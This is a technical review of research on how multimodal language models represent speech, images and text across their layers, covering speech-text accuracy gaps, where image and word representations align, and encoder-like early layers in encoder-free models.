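Speech language models often answer a question less accurately when they hear it than when they read it. Many papers call this drop the modality gap, a term also used for a distance between vectors. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, measured the accuracy drop in four models on SpeechMMLU, a test of knowledge, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

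| Model | Drop on SpeechMMLU (points) | Drop on BBH (points) | Speech–text similarity in middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 | Clear |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 | Clear |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 59 | about 12 | Broad, less specific to particular layers |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 | Weak |

The drop also depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-Omni, most of the BBH drop came from puzzles that require following a chain of statements about who is telling the truth. Accuracy on these fell from 89.6 per cent for typed questions to 52.0 per cent for spoken ones, while accuracy on navigation problems was the same for both.

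Misheard words explain only part of the gap between speech and text. Hsu and colleagues found that the model scored 72.7 per cent on BBH when given the original text, 67.4 per cent when given automatic transcripts of the spoken questions, and 59.9 per cent when given the speech directly. On SpeechMMLU, however, it scored lower with transcripts than with direct speech. Transcription can also change a question's format, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of mishearing.

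On questions that depended on tone, pauses or background sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with text alone, although differences in answer format contributed to the gap. The drop from text to speech on ordinary questions therefore concerns the words that both share, and is not a general weakness of audio input.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, separated the drop in scores from typed to spoken questions from the damage that speech training does to the language model itself. They trained eight speech models from four language models, using 1,604 hours of synthetic spoken questions. On average, the speech models scored about 25 points lower on spoken questions than the original language models did on typed ones. Training lowered scores on typed questions by about 9 points, and the trained models scored about 16 points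 lower still on spoken questions.

Comparisons between commercial products can exaggerate the effect of speech, because the voice and text systems are different models. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.8 per cent on mathematics with text, while the voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1 per cent. *τ-Voice* (2026) tests agents on customer-service-style tasks. In its headline comparison, the best voice agent scored 51 per cent with clean audio. GPT-5 scored 85 per cent with text, but GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, scored only 54 per cent. In another comparison, which pools two runs, GPT-4.1 scored 76 per cent and the voice agents scored between 42 and 68 per cent, so the choice of text model does not explain the whole difference.

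### Whether internal similarity predicts the drop

Xiang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each spoken question and of its transcript, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages at every layer. Across checkpoints of models trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, this similarity explained 75 per cent of the variation in how much performance dropped when questions were spoken instead of written. A score based on the best-matching speech vector for each text token explained 81 per cent. When training changed all the weights, cosine similarity explained only 39 per cent.

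Training time may account for part of the correlation, because the checkpoints came from the same few training runs and longer training generally raised similarity and reduced the drop. A smaller drop also doesn't always mean better answers to spoken questions. In one fully trained 7-billion-parameter model, the drop shrank from 13.1 to 10.9 points between steps 6,000 and 10,000 because the typed score fell more than the spoken score, which went from 48.8 to 48.3.

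An intervention gave more direct but mixed evidence. Xiang and colleagues took the three speech vectors that matched the text worst and rotated them to match the direction of the corresponding text vectors. Accuracy on spoken questions rose in three of four models, for example from 45.8 to 49.2 per cent in a LoRA-trained Llama model that scored 53.2 per cent on typed questions. In the fourth model, it fell from 36.5 to 32.9 per cent. Matching the vectors' lengths instead usually reduced accuracy.

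Hsu and colleagues show that a model can represent speech and text similarly in its middle layers without favouring the same answer for both. They paired each text token with its matching stretch of speech and computed the similarity (CKA) between the two sets of hidden states. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, CKA was high in the middle layers, but the late layers still favoured different answers for speech and text. Qwen2-Audio had low CKA in all layers, but its BBH score dropped the least from text to speech. A small drop can mean that a model answers both versions badly, so these results do not establish how similarity relates to performance.

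To trace the answers, the researchers measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. Over the last six layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, this margin was 0.14 higher for text on questions the model answered correctly only when typed, and 0.23 higher for speech on those it answered correctly only when spoken. Some difference is almost inevitable because they grouped the questions by the final answer, but it is useful to know that the difference appears after the middle layers, where the representations match.

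The late layers also spread their attention over more positions when the input was speech. Concentrating that attention made Qwen2.5-Omni favour one answer more strongly, but not necessarily the right one, so the experiment does not show that scattered attention causes the wrong answers.

Shared neurons are no better at predicting performance. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) reports that speech and text share 45 to 47 per cent of language-selective neurons in Qwen2-Audio, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in SeamlessM4T. These neurons distinguish languages, so speech and text can share many of them even if the model represents their meaning differently.

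### Methods that narrow the drop

Shortening the spoken input helps a little even without further training. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 178 BBH questions correctly only when they were typed. Playing the recordings 1.2 times as fast corrected 61 of these, and cutting silences corrected 68. Both changes also introduced new errors, so overall accuracy rose by only about two points.

Distillation trains a speech model to reproduce the original language model's probabilities for the next word. Cuervo and colleagues found that with ordinary next-word training on speech, the model's predictions from speech and text diverged further as the data grew. Distillation brought them closer, even though the recordings covered only a narrow range of subjects. The researchers then added a small amount of synthetic speech on subjects where the predictions still differed most. After this, their 3-billion-parameter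 model scored an average of 4.6 points below what the original language model scored on typed questions, down from 8.0. Qwen2.5-Omni, which trained on more than ten times as much speech data, had a shortfall of 5.0 points.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, trained speech models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. They rewarded correct answers and added two optional rewards, one for hidden states similar to those from typed questions and one for answers similar in meaning to correct answers to typed questions. The table gives the average accuracy of a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal on two multiple-choice tests. The recovery rate is its accuracy on spoken questions as a share of the original language model's accuracy on typed questions.

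| Training | Spoken | Typed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2% | 78.1% | 79.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.5% | 79.2% | 91.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on typed questions only | 76.9% | 83.8% | 96.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on both, correctness reward | 73.2% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
| With reward for similar hidden states | 75.8% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| With reward for similar answers | 78.7% | 83.6% | 99.2% |
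| With both added rewards | 79.6% | 83.6% | 100.3% |

A model can reach a recovery rate of 100 per cent and still do worse on spoken questions than on typed ones, because training also improves its typed answers. With both added rewards, the model still scored four points lower on spoken questions. Training on typed questions alone raised spoken accuracy by almost 14 points, which is strong evidence that improvements learned from text can carry over to speech.

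Rewarding similar hidden states did not help every model. It lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken accuracy from 77.1 to 76.5 per cent, while rewarding similar answers raised it to 77.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni, which had already been trained extensively, works better when it can process speech somewhat differently from text. The changes are small, but Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with another method.

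Kim and colleagues matched the number of speech vectors to the number of text tokens, then trained each speech vector to point in the same direction as its text counterpart. At the input to the language model, CKA between speech and text was 0.64, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for four existing models. A second version, trained with a contrastive loss instead, reached 0.71 but scored 48.8 per cent on a spoken reasoning test, compared with 52.9 per cent for the first version. The first version still scored higher, at 58.9 per cent, when it received the questions as text.

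## At which layer images and words align in vision-language models

In SALMONN, speech and text became more similar over most of the layers. In several studies of adapter-based vision-language models (VLMs), researchers reported a similar pattern for images and concluded that images and words align only in the middle or late layers. Wybitul and colleagues dispute this because they found a match in layer 1 of Gemma 3. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers define a match differently. Some test whether image tokens resemble ordinary text at the same layer. Others first subtract what all images have in common, or compare image tokens with text from later layers.

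### Separate regions inside a frozen language model

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, connected pretrained encoders for images, video and sound to language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and trained only the connecting network. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors of each input and compared the averages by cosine similarity. Texts were very similar to other texts, but the similarity between text and the other modalities was only about 0.1 in a model built on Vicuna and 0.15 in a variant of LLaVA-1.5. These are raw similarities, so text and the other modalities could still share a component even though their vectors lie in separate regions, as in the worked example with four vectors.

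The two modalities looked more alike inside the layers. A layer does not replace a hidden state but adds to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

In the two models, the attention outputs for text had similarities of 0.45 and 0.58 to those for the other modalities, far higher than the similarities between the hidden states. The similarity between individual image and text tokens also rose with depth. Shukor and Cord conclude that each layer moves the two regions slightly closer together, although they never merge.

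Shukor and Cord measured alignment as the cosine similarity between the image tokens at the language model's input and the text tokens at each layer. Across checkpoints of one LLaVA variant, and across several variants, higher alignment went with better results on multimodal benchmarks and fewer hallucinations, meaning descriptions of objects that are not in the picture. Shukor and Cord call poor alignment one of the main causes of hallucination, but the correlation is weak evidence for that because alignment and benchmark results both improve during training.

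A model can represent inputs in separate regions and still process them with many of the same weights. Shukor and Cord scored each weight by its size and by how strongly an input activated it, then compared the highest-scoring weights for different datasets. For two sets of questions about images, 69 per cent of the weights selected for either set were selected for both. The overlap between questions about images and captions for sounds was 67 per cent. Random selections would overlap by 54 per cent if each kept 70 per cent of the weights, or by 33 per cent if each kept half; the study used both settings. The method itself produces some overlap, because a weight's size is the same for every input.

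### The evidence for late alignment

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, also used a frozen language model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. They connected it to a frozen CLIP encoder with a single trained matrix. Because the language model never adapted to images, they could use existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had learned to reconstruct Gemma-2's hidden states for text. If image tokens are made of the same features as text, these SAEs should reconstruct them well too. At each layer, the researchers computed the error

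E = (1/N) Σᵢ |vᵢ − SAE(vᵢ)|²

where vᵢ is the hidden state of image token i and N is the number of image tokens. They also measured what share of the SAE's features each image token activated, since a hidden state for text activates only a few. Finally, they took the three features that responded most strongly to each image, leaving out those that respond to a large share of inputs, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of their descriptions matched the picture. For comparison, they ran the same tests on prompts that gave the relevant information in words.

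The error and the number of active features fell, and the descriptions matched the images much more often, with all three measures levelling off at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features until the middle-to-late layers.

The error is the least reliable of the three measures because it depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. If an SAE misses a tenth of a vector's length, the squared error is 100 for a vector of length 100 and 400 for one of length 200. In Shukor and Cord's LLaVA variants, the vectors for image tokens were much longer than those for text tokens in the early layers but not in later ones. If the same was true of this model, the error could have fallen without any change in meaning. Vector length is less likely to explain the better match between descriptions and images.

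In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens and found that images and words align in late layers. They took 170 photographs with large objects and counted how many of each object's patches the lens decoded as the object's name. In LLaVA-1.5, the share was 23.7 per cent at the best layer, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL, it was 6.5 per cent, also at a late layer, though some patches matched in early layers too. They chose the best layer separately for each image, so any fixed layer would score lower. But they counted only the object's class name, while the lens often returned something more specific, such as "diam" (from "diamond") for the pattern on a sweater.

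Venhoff and colleagues object that the logit lens cannot show when alignment begins, because it is unreliable in early layers. Neo and colleagues' other experiments avoid this problem by intervening in the model. When they replaced the tokens for an object's patches and the adjacent ones, about 33 tokens, with an average image token, LLaVA stopped mentioning the object in 72 per cent of the descriptions that had included it. Replacing 40 random tokens had this effect in only 2 per cent. Information about an object is therefore mostly located where the object appears in the image.

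They then stopped the last token, which the model uses to predict its answer, from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours. Doing this in the first ten layers did not affect accuracy, but doing it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82 per cent of its original level. This shows in which layers LLaVA uses the object's patches to produce an answer, but the patches could have resembled words much earlier.

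### Synthesising an image from a word

Wybitul and colleagues started from the word instead of the image. They searched for a picture whose hidden state points in the same direction as the word's, then checked whether the picture shows what the word means. For "Jupiter" at layer 10, the procedure is:

1. Give the model the word "Jupiter", average the hidden states of its tokens at layer 10, and centre the result by subtracting the average for 100 assorted words.
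2. Give the model an image that starts out plain grey. At layer 10, subtract the average patch of a grey picture from every patch.
3. Combine the patches into one vector, giving more weight to patches that already resemble the word and to those near the centre. This encourages a single object in the middle of the picture.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image vector and the word vector, and adjust the image to increase it. Repeat this 600 times.
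5. Show the finished image to GPT-5, which played no part in the search, and ask what it depicts.

Without a safeguard, the search would probably find adversarial patterns, which look like noise but happen to produce the desired hidden state in one particular model. The researchers reduced this risk by building the image from 23 adjustable components, with resolutions from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels:

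image = grey + ½ tanh(Σᵣ upscale(componentᵣ))

The tanh function keeps every pixel within the valid range. A change to a coarse component affects a large area, so the search can form whole shapes as well as fine texture. At every step, the procedure shifts the image by up to 56 pixels in each direction and adds random noise, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The test with GPT-5 is a further check, because a pattern that exploits the quirks of Gemma 3 is unlikely to look like Jupiter to a different model.

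### What the synthesised images show

Wybitul and colleagues tested more than 100 concepts at seven of the 34 layers in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They asked GPT-5 to name what each image showed, with or without a hint about the category, such as "animal". At layer 1, with hints, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70 per cent of the seasons, half of the activities and 30 per cent of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer.

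Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable, at about 45 per cent in layers 1 and 5. The researchers argue that a hint still leaves dozens or hundreds of possible answers in most categories. That is true of animals, but there are only four seasons, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The animal results are the best evidence for early alignment, though they come from only ten animals.

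Some images contained the concept's written name instead of depicting the concept. When GPT-5 recognised an object or city without a hint, this was often because the name was written in the image. Such images show that the model connects a word written in a picture with the same word as text, which is a weaker finding than a link between a kettle's appearance and the word "kettle". Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many images contained writing.

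Recognition fell to nearly zero for most categories at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered. If alignment happened late, the middle layers should match better than the early ones, not worse. The drop may be specific to Gemma 3, because animals remained recognisable throughout the layers of another model, InternVL 3.

A simpler test with real photographs suggests that the match persists in Gemma 3's middle layers but that averaging image patches hides it. The researchers compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit, averaging the patches of each photograph. In early and late layers, each word was more similar to its own fruit. From about layer 15 to layer 22, both words were more similar to white noise than to any of the photographs. But when the researchers used only the best-matching patch of each photograph, the right fruit still scored higher in these layers.

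A synthesis may fail only because the search missed a suitable image, not because alignment is absent, so Wybitul and colleagues treat their recognition rates as a lower bound. A successful synthesis shows that at least one image points in the word's direction after centring, but not that typical photographs do, or that the model's later layers use that direction.

### Why different tests find different layers

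Venhoff and colleagues tested whether an image token closely resembles a hidden state that text produces at the same layer. By this test, a large offset between image and text vectors counts as a mismatch, even if the vectors otherwise agree. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted the offset before comparing directions, a step that determined the result in the example with four vectors. Both studies measure closeness, but Venhoff and colleagues used a much stricter standard. Neither study tests matching structure or interchangeability.

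The models also differed. Gemma 3's developers trained its language model on images, while Venhoff and colleagues kept theirs frozen. Venhoff and colleagues' model scored 39.6 per cent on a standard test of questions about images, compared with 62.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. Training on images might therefore have moved alignment to earlier layers in Gemma 3.

Krojer and colleagues provide evidence against that explanation, because they also froze their language models yet found that most image tokens had interpretable neighbours at every layer, including the input. Their method compares each image token with hidden states from about three million short captions, stored at eight layers. Under the logit lens, fewer than a quarter of the same models' image tokens were interpretable in the early layers, but the share was much higher in most models' late layers. The same model can therefore appear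 to align early or late depending on how its image tokens are read.

Early image tokens can also be compared with stored hidden states of text. In a model that combined OLMo with the SigLIP encoder, most of the nearest neighbours of image tokens at the input were text states from layer 8. In one based on Qwen2, the closest text states always came from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". Text enters the model as separate word pieces, which acquire their meaning in context over several layers, whereas an image has already passed through an encoder, so its tokens can carry information about whole objects from the start.

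This would explain why Venhoff and colleagues' SAEs fitted early image tokens poorly. The SAE for layer 2 had learned only from text at layer 2, while the image tokens there may have resembled text from layer 8 or 16. An encoder does not seem to need language training to produce such tokens, since DINOv2, which learned without captions, gave similarly interpretable ones. Early alignment would mean something different in a model without an encoder, because the transformer's own layers would have produced it.

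| Study | What image tokens are compared with | Image average subtracted? | Where the match appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features at the same layer | No | From about layer 18 of 26 |
| Neo and colleagues | The output layer's words | No | Best at about layer 26 of 33 |
| Krojer and colleagues | Text in context from eight layers | No | At every layer, from the input |
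| Wybitul and colleagues | A word at the same layer | Yes | From layer 1, with a drop in the middle |

Krojer and colleagues could find an early match without centring because the candidates they ranked were all text. A constant offset between images and text hardly affects the order of such candidates, as in a caption search with CLIP. The offset is a bigger problem for the logit lens if it favours certain output words, such as the punctuation reported in *When Language Overwrites Vision*.

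The early match is therefore probably real, but it is a match in content between image tokens and text the model has already processed in context. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this match. Their stored captions come from a dataset of image descriptions, which may make visual interpretations easier to find.

### How little image tokens change between layers

If image tokens already carry information about objects at the input, later layers may have little to add. Shukor and Cord found that image tokens change much less than text tokens from layer to layer, as did Krojer and colleagues. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in PaliGemma, an 18-layer VLM. The similarity between an image token's hidden states at successive layers stayed high for the first ten layers and fell only to about 0.91 between layers 14 and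 15. Text tokens changed sharply at layer 7, while image tokens barely changed.

The researchers then replaced hidden states in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far the model's output probabilities shifted. The divergence was 0.20 when they replaced the hidden states of image tokens and 34.23 when they replaced those of text tokens. They take this as proof that image tokens undergo little or no transformation.

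The comparison exaggerates the difference. Replacing the text states also replaces the state from which the model predicts the next word, so a large shift is almost inevitable. When image states are replaced this late, the change affects only what the last few layers still use from them. The shift was larger, at 0.89, when the researchers put early image states into the middle layers. Most tests also used only 100 to 200 examples.

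Shukor and Cord's evidence is more convincing because they measured performance. They skipped the feed-forward computation for many image tokens from a chosen layer onwards, and accuracy fell only slightly. The length of the image tokens' vectors may partly explain this, since adding the same update to a longer vector changes its direction less.

Slow change appears to conflict with the finding that image tokens become easier to read as words in later layers. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) even reports that image and text tokens merge in deeper layers when the image forms part of the input sequence, as in most adapter-based models, but stay apart when the model injects image information separately at each layer. This result comes from plots of only three directions, and two sets of vectors that overlap in those can still differ in many others. Shukor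 and Cord's plots show image and text tokens staying separate. Both sets of results could hold if a large offset persists while small updates bring the rest of the vector closer to particular words.

Shanbhag and colleagues suggest that VLMs process text first and retrieve visual information late, and that this delay contributes to their weaker performance on visual tasks. Their attention measurements for PaliGemma fit this account, since the final token attends most to the image near the end of the network. Image tokens could still become meaningful earlier under this account, as long as the model retrieves information from them late.

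### How preceding text changes image tokens

Shanbhag and colleagues placed the image before the text in their experiments. In Qwen2-VL, image tokens did not attend to text tokens, which the researchers interpret as a bias in the model. A simpler explanation is that tokens in such models cannot attend to later tokens.

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 a question followed by an image of coloured shapes. The questions included how many shapes were green and what was to the left of a blue square. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. Accuracy was close to chance (50 per cent) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when no text came before the image or when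 the text only described the objects, so the question itself must have changed the image tokens.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers computed the average difference between an object's hidden states when the question was about it and when it was not. They then added this difference, a vector, to the hidden states of other objects. In an image with one green shape, for example, adding it to a blue cross could make Qwen2.5-VL count two green shapes. This worked in about 60 per cent of counting questions and almost always in the other tasks, while random vectors of the same length did much worse. Vectors computed from the coloured shapes also worked on ordinary photographs. The researchers changed 15 consecutive layers at a time, so the experiment does not show which layer matters most.

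Preceding text also changed how strongly the image tokens represented particular attributes. An instruction to focus on shape or colour strengthened the direction for that attribute of each object. When a question identified an object only by its position, the late layers strengthened the directions for both its shape and its colour. When Song and colleagues froze the object's tokens from a chosen layer onwards, Qwen2.5-VL's preference for the right answer fell, even if the tokens were frozen only in the last layers.

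These results are compatible with slow change for two reasons. First, the text came before the image here, so it could affect the image tokens. Second, a small change in a token's vector can change its meaning. In the example with four vectors, the images of a dog and a car have a cosine similarity of 0.92 despite their different meanings. A token could therefore switch from one meaning to the other between two layers while its similarity to its previous state stayed close to the lowest value that Shanbhag and colleagues report.

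## Models that take in pixels and sound without a separate encoder

When image tokens resemble words in the first layer of an adapter-based model, the pretrained encoder may be the cause. Encoder-free models are a cleaner test because any link to words must form in the transformer's own layers. Two studies from autumn 2026 found that the early layers of such models act much like an encoder, processing images and sound largely in isolation. Neither directly tested whether a picture, a sound and a word with the same meaning have nearby vectors.

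### How Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small receive their inputs

Gemma 4 12B converts each square of an image into a vector with a single matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind adds position information based on the square's coordinates, because a list of squares does not show how they were arranged. Sound does not need this information, because the order of the tokens already gives the order in time.

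Inkling-Small prepares its inputs a little more. A four-layer network converts each patch of 40 by 40 pixels into one vector. For sound, the model receives a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the larger Inkling model, which has the same architecture, rounds the values for each 100-millisecond chunk to fixed levels, looks up a learned vector for each rounded value, and adds the vectors together.

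Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) calls the image component a "hierarchical patch encoder", so "encoder-free" is a matter of degree. But this component produces one vector per patch, and only the transformer can connect a dog's ear in one patch with its nose in another.

### How much the accompanying text and images matter

A separate encoder gives the same output whatever accompanies its input. Harwath and colleagues therefore tested whether a recording's hidden states stay the same when the text and image around it change. They ran 1,000 spoken sentences through each model with a neutral text and a black-to-white gradient image. They then changed the context in four ways: an instruction to transcribe the speech, an instruction to recognise the emotion, a real photograph, and the photograph with the transcription instruction. At each layer, they used CKA to compare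 the recording's hidden states with those from the neutral run.

In Gemma 4 12B, CKA stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 of 48 in every condition and then fell gradually. In Inkling-Small, CKA stayed very high through nearly all 42 layers, with a small dip at layer 14 and a clear drop at the last layer.

For images, the researchers used 797 COCO photographs, each with blank text, its own caption or the captions of other photographs. They could not vary the sound for Gemma 4 12B, because its format places sound after images and each token attends only to earlier ones. CKA stayed close to 1 until layer 12 and then dropped quickly. Inkling-Small's image tokens were almost unaffected until layer 10 and only slightly sensitive after that.

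CKA can miss some effects of context. It compares centred vectors, so it would still be 1 if an instruction added the same vector to every speech token. Such shifts are plausible, since Song and colleagues found that a question moves the tokens of the relevant object in a consistent direction. Harwath and colleagues also averaged each photograph's hidden states over 60 mismatched captions, which would cancel much of any single caption's effect.

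The researchers' patching experiment, which joins separately processed inputs partway through the model, avoids these problems because it measures whether the model answers correctly. It used OmniBench, whose 1,142 questions each require both an image and a recording, and padding replaced the missing inputs in each separate run. When the researchers joined the inputs anywhere up to layer 12, accuracy stayed close to normal (40.4 per cent for Gemma 4 12B and 43.8 per cent for Inkling-Small). When they joined them later, accuracy eventually fell to chance (25 per cent) for Gemma 4 12B and to about 37 per cent for Inkling-Small. With this many questions, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of accuracy from separate processing.

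Inkling-Small's drop is surprising because its image and sound tokens hardly changed with context in nearly all layers. The boundary tokens, which mark where one modality ends and the next begins, seem to explain the drop. After layer 12, these tokens differed sharply between separate and joint processing, while the image, sound and question tokens stayed similar. Inkling-Small apparently stores much of its cross-modal information in the boundary tokens, so a comparison of image and sound tokens would miss it.

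### From waveform to sentence

To find out what the early layers compute, Harwath and colleagues used a correlation measure similar to SVCCA to compare the speech tokens at each layer with several descriptions of the same speech. At the input, Gemma 4 12B's tokens had little in common with a mel spectrogram, but by layer 3 the score was 0.95. The model had learned to perform a frequency analysis that Inkling-Small receives as input.

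Similarity to individual speech sounds peaked at layer 8 in Gemma 4 12B and layer 7 in Inkling-Small, and similarity to word identity peaked at layer 9 in both. Scores for parts of speech and word meanings peaked alongside word identity, and then all of these scores fell. From layer 10 onwards, the tokens grew more similar to sentence embeddings that a separate text model produced from the transcripts. This is the study's closest evidence on meaning shared between speech and text, but it concerns only matching structure, because the text embeddings come from another model.

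Gemma 4 12B's early layers work better as an encoder for some tasks than for others. A classifier using the first 12 layers identified spoken keywords with 96.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.3 per cent for a large version of HuBERT. But the error rate for individual speech sounds was 11.1 per cent, compared with HuBERT's 3.5 per cent. On ten image tasks, layer 10 averaged 58.4, while small versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 averaged 70.1 and 73.6.

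The researchers also trained smaller networks to reproduce how the first 12 layers process sound alone. A network with about 7 per cent of the parameters kept most of the performance on speech tasks. The sound encoder can therefore be separated from the rest of these layers, even though the same weights process every modality in Gemma 4 12B.

### Thirty-one concepts as pictures and sounds

In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) collected 40 photographs and 40 sound clips for each of 31 concepts, including cows, sirens and car horns. Their encoder-free models were Gemma 4 12B, EVE and Fuyu, and of these they tested only Gemma 4 12B with sound. They also studied the early-fusion model Chameleon and, for comparison, the adapter-based models LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni and Qwen2-Audio.

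At each layer, they averaged the tokens of each image or clip and trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from that average. Random guessing would be right 3.2 per cent of the time.

| Encoder-free model | Input | Accuracy before the first layer | Accuracy at a later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Images | 8.4% | 95.5% (layer 21) |
| EVE | Images | 23.5% | 92.6% (layer 23) |
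| Fuyu | Images | 9.7% | 91.3% (layer 32) |
| Gemma 4 12B | Sounds | 5.2% | 87.7% (layer 6) |

In the adapter-based models, the encoder had already made the concepts easy to distinguish. Accuracy before the first layer was 94.2 per cent for images in Qwen3-VL and 96.8 per cent for sounds in Qwen2-Audio. This may help explain the early match between images and words in adapter-based models. Gemma 4 12B is unlikely to have such a match at its input, because tokens that hardly distinguish a cow from a siren cannot match the right word by meaning. However, averaging the tokens may hide some information in individual patches.

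A linear classifier's accuracy on environmental sounds fell to 36.1 per cent by the last layer of Gemma 4 12B, while it stayed above 97 per cent in Qwen2-Audio. But for speech, Gemma 4 12B's representations remained very similar to the meaning of the whole sentence. The model may process environmental sounds differently from speech, or it may still represent the concept in a form that a linear classifier cannot read from the averaged representation.

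Ogata and Nakashima trained separate classifiers for images and sounds but do not report whether a classifier trained on images works on sounds. High accuracy on each does not show that it would, because Karki and colleagues found that encoders trained without captions could recognise both photographs and written words while transfer between the two stayed near chance.

The researchers also compared the models' layers with those of existing encoders. The first layers of Gemma 4 12B, EVE and Fuyu best matched the earliest layers of DINOv2, and their deeper layers matched its later ones. In Qwen3-VL, the input already best matched layer 19 of DINOv2. For sound, CKA between Gemma 4 12B and a dedicated audio encoder rose from 0 at the input to 0.89 at layers 4 and 5, then fell to 0.23 by the last layer.

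### When the answer stops depending on image tokens

To test how deep into the network a model needs its image tokens, Ogata and Nakashima added strong random noise to them after one layer at a time. They then asked the model whether the thing pictured was alive, using 124 images. In Gemma 4 12B, noise at most layers up to 22 reduced accuracy to about 64.5 per cent, the score for always giving the more common answer. With noise at layer 24 or later, accuracy was at least 95 per cent. By that depth, other tokens already held the information needed for the answer. Noise in the sound tokens had a much weaker effect but stopped mattering at about the same depth. Chameleon became less dependent on its image tokens much earlier, between layers 8 and 11.

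The boundary at layer 23 is compatible with the one Harwath and colleagues found at layer 12. Up to layer 12, Gemma 4 12B can process the modalities separately without a measurable loss. From there to about layer 23, the modalities need to interact, and the answer still depends on the image tokens. The noise experiment shows that these tokens are necessary, but it does not show that tokens from another modality could replace them.

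### Comparing the directions that images, sounds and text use

Ogata and Nakashima compared images, sounds and written descriptions of the samples inside Gemma 4 12B. For each modality and layer, they found the k directions in which the centred vectors varied most, usually with k = 20. They then computed

overlap = (1/k) Σⱼ cos θⱼ

where the θⱼ are the principal angles between the two sets of directions, found by pairing up the directions that lie closest together. The overlap is 1 if both modalities vary within the same 20-dimensional space and 0 if their spaces are at right angles. Random spaces of this size had an overlap of 0.06.

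In Gemma 4 12B, the overlap between images and text rose from 0.06 at the input to 0.53 at layer 19, shortly before the answer stopped depending on image tokens, and then fell. The overlap averaged only 0.15 across layers for images and sounds, and 0.14 for text and sounds. In the adapter-based Qwen3-Omni, the overlap between images and sounds rose steadily with depth. Chameleon's image–text overlap never exceeded 0.09, so a model can use its image tokens without the strong overlap found in Gemma 4 12B.

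Matching inputs can have distant vectors even when overlap is high. If images of dogs lie at 1 and images of cars at −1 along some direction, while the positions are reversed for text, the overlap is perfect but each picture lies nearer to the wrong word. Shuffling which description goes with which image would also leave the overlap unchanged. Low overlap is somewhat more informative, because centred vectors from two modalities cannot be close if they vary in unrelated directions. But an average overlap of 0.15 over 20 directions could include as many as three that images and sounds share completely.

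### How much of the separation is learned

Part of the separation comes from the models' design. Each modality has its own input projection, and its tokens are next to each other in the sequence. In both models, five of every six layers restrict attention to a window of nearby tokens. Only about two of the first 12 layers therefore let a token attend to all earlier tokens, so distant text has few chances to affect an image or recording. Neither study tested an untrained version of the model, whose tokens might also react little to context.

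Gemma 4 12B very likely learned its encoder-like processing during training. No component in the model computes a spectrogram, and random weights would be very unlikely to raise concept recognition from 8.4 to 95.5 per cent. Google DeepMind trained the model from scratch, so its early layers did not come from an older text-only model.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* compares the training of encoder-free and encoder-based models with matching data and settings. Loss on multimodal data fell smoothly in the encoder-based models, but in the encoder-free models it fell slowly and then dropped sharply. In an 8-billion-parameter model, attention to image tokens in layer 12 rose from 0.217 before this drop to 0.645 after it. The researchers suggest that image tokens at first contain little useful information, so text tokens give them little attention. Because training scores only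 the text predictions, image tokens improve only to the extent that text tokens attend to them.

After training, image tokens in the encoder-free models moved away from their input values in much earlier layers than in the encoder-based ones, while both types processed text almost identically. So the encoder-free models had learned an early stage of processing specific to images. They were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks, and their image tokens used a narrower selection of these networks. Some of this learned encoder may therefore consist of separate weights. That is possible in Inkling-Small, which is also a mixture-of-experts model, but not in Gemma 4 12B.

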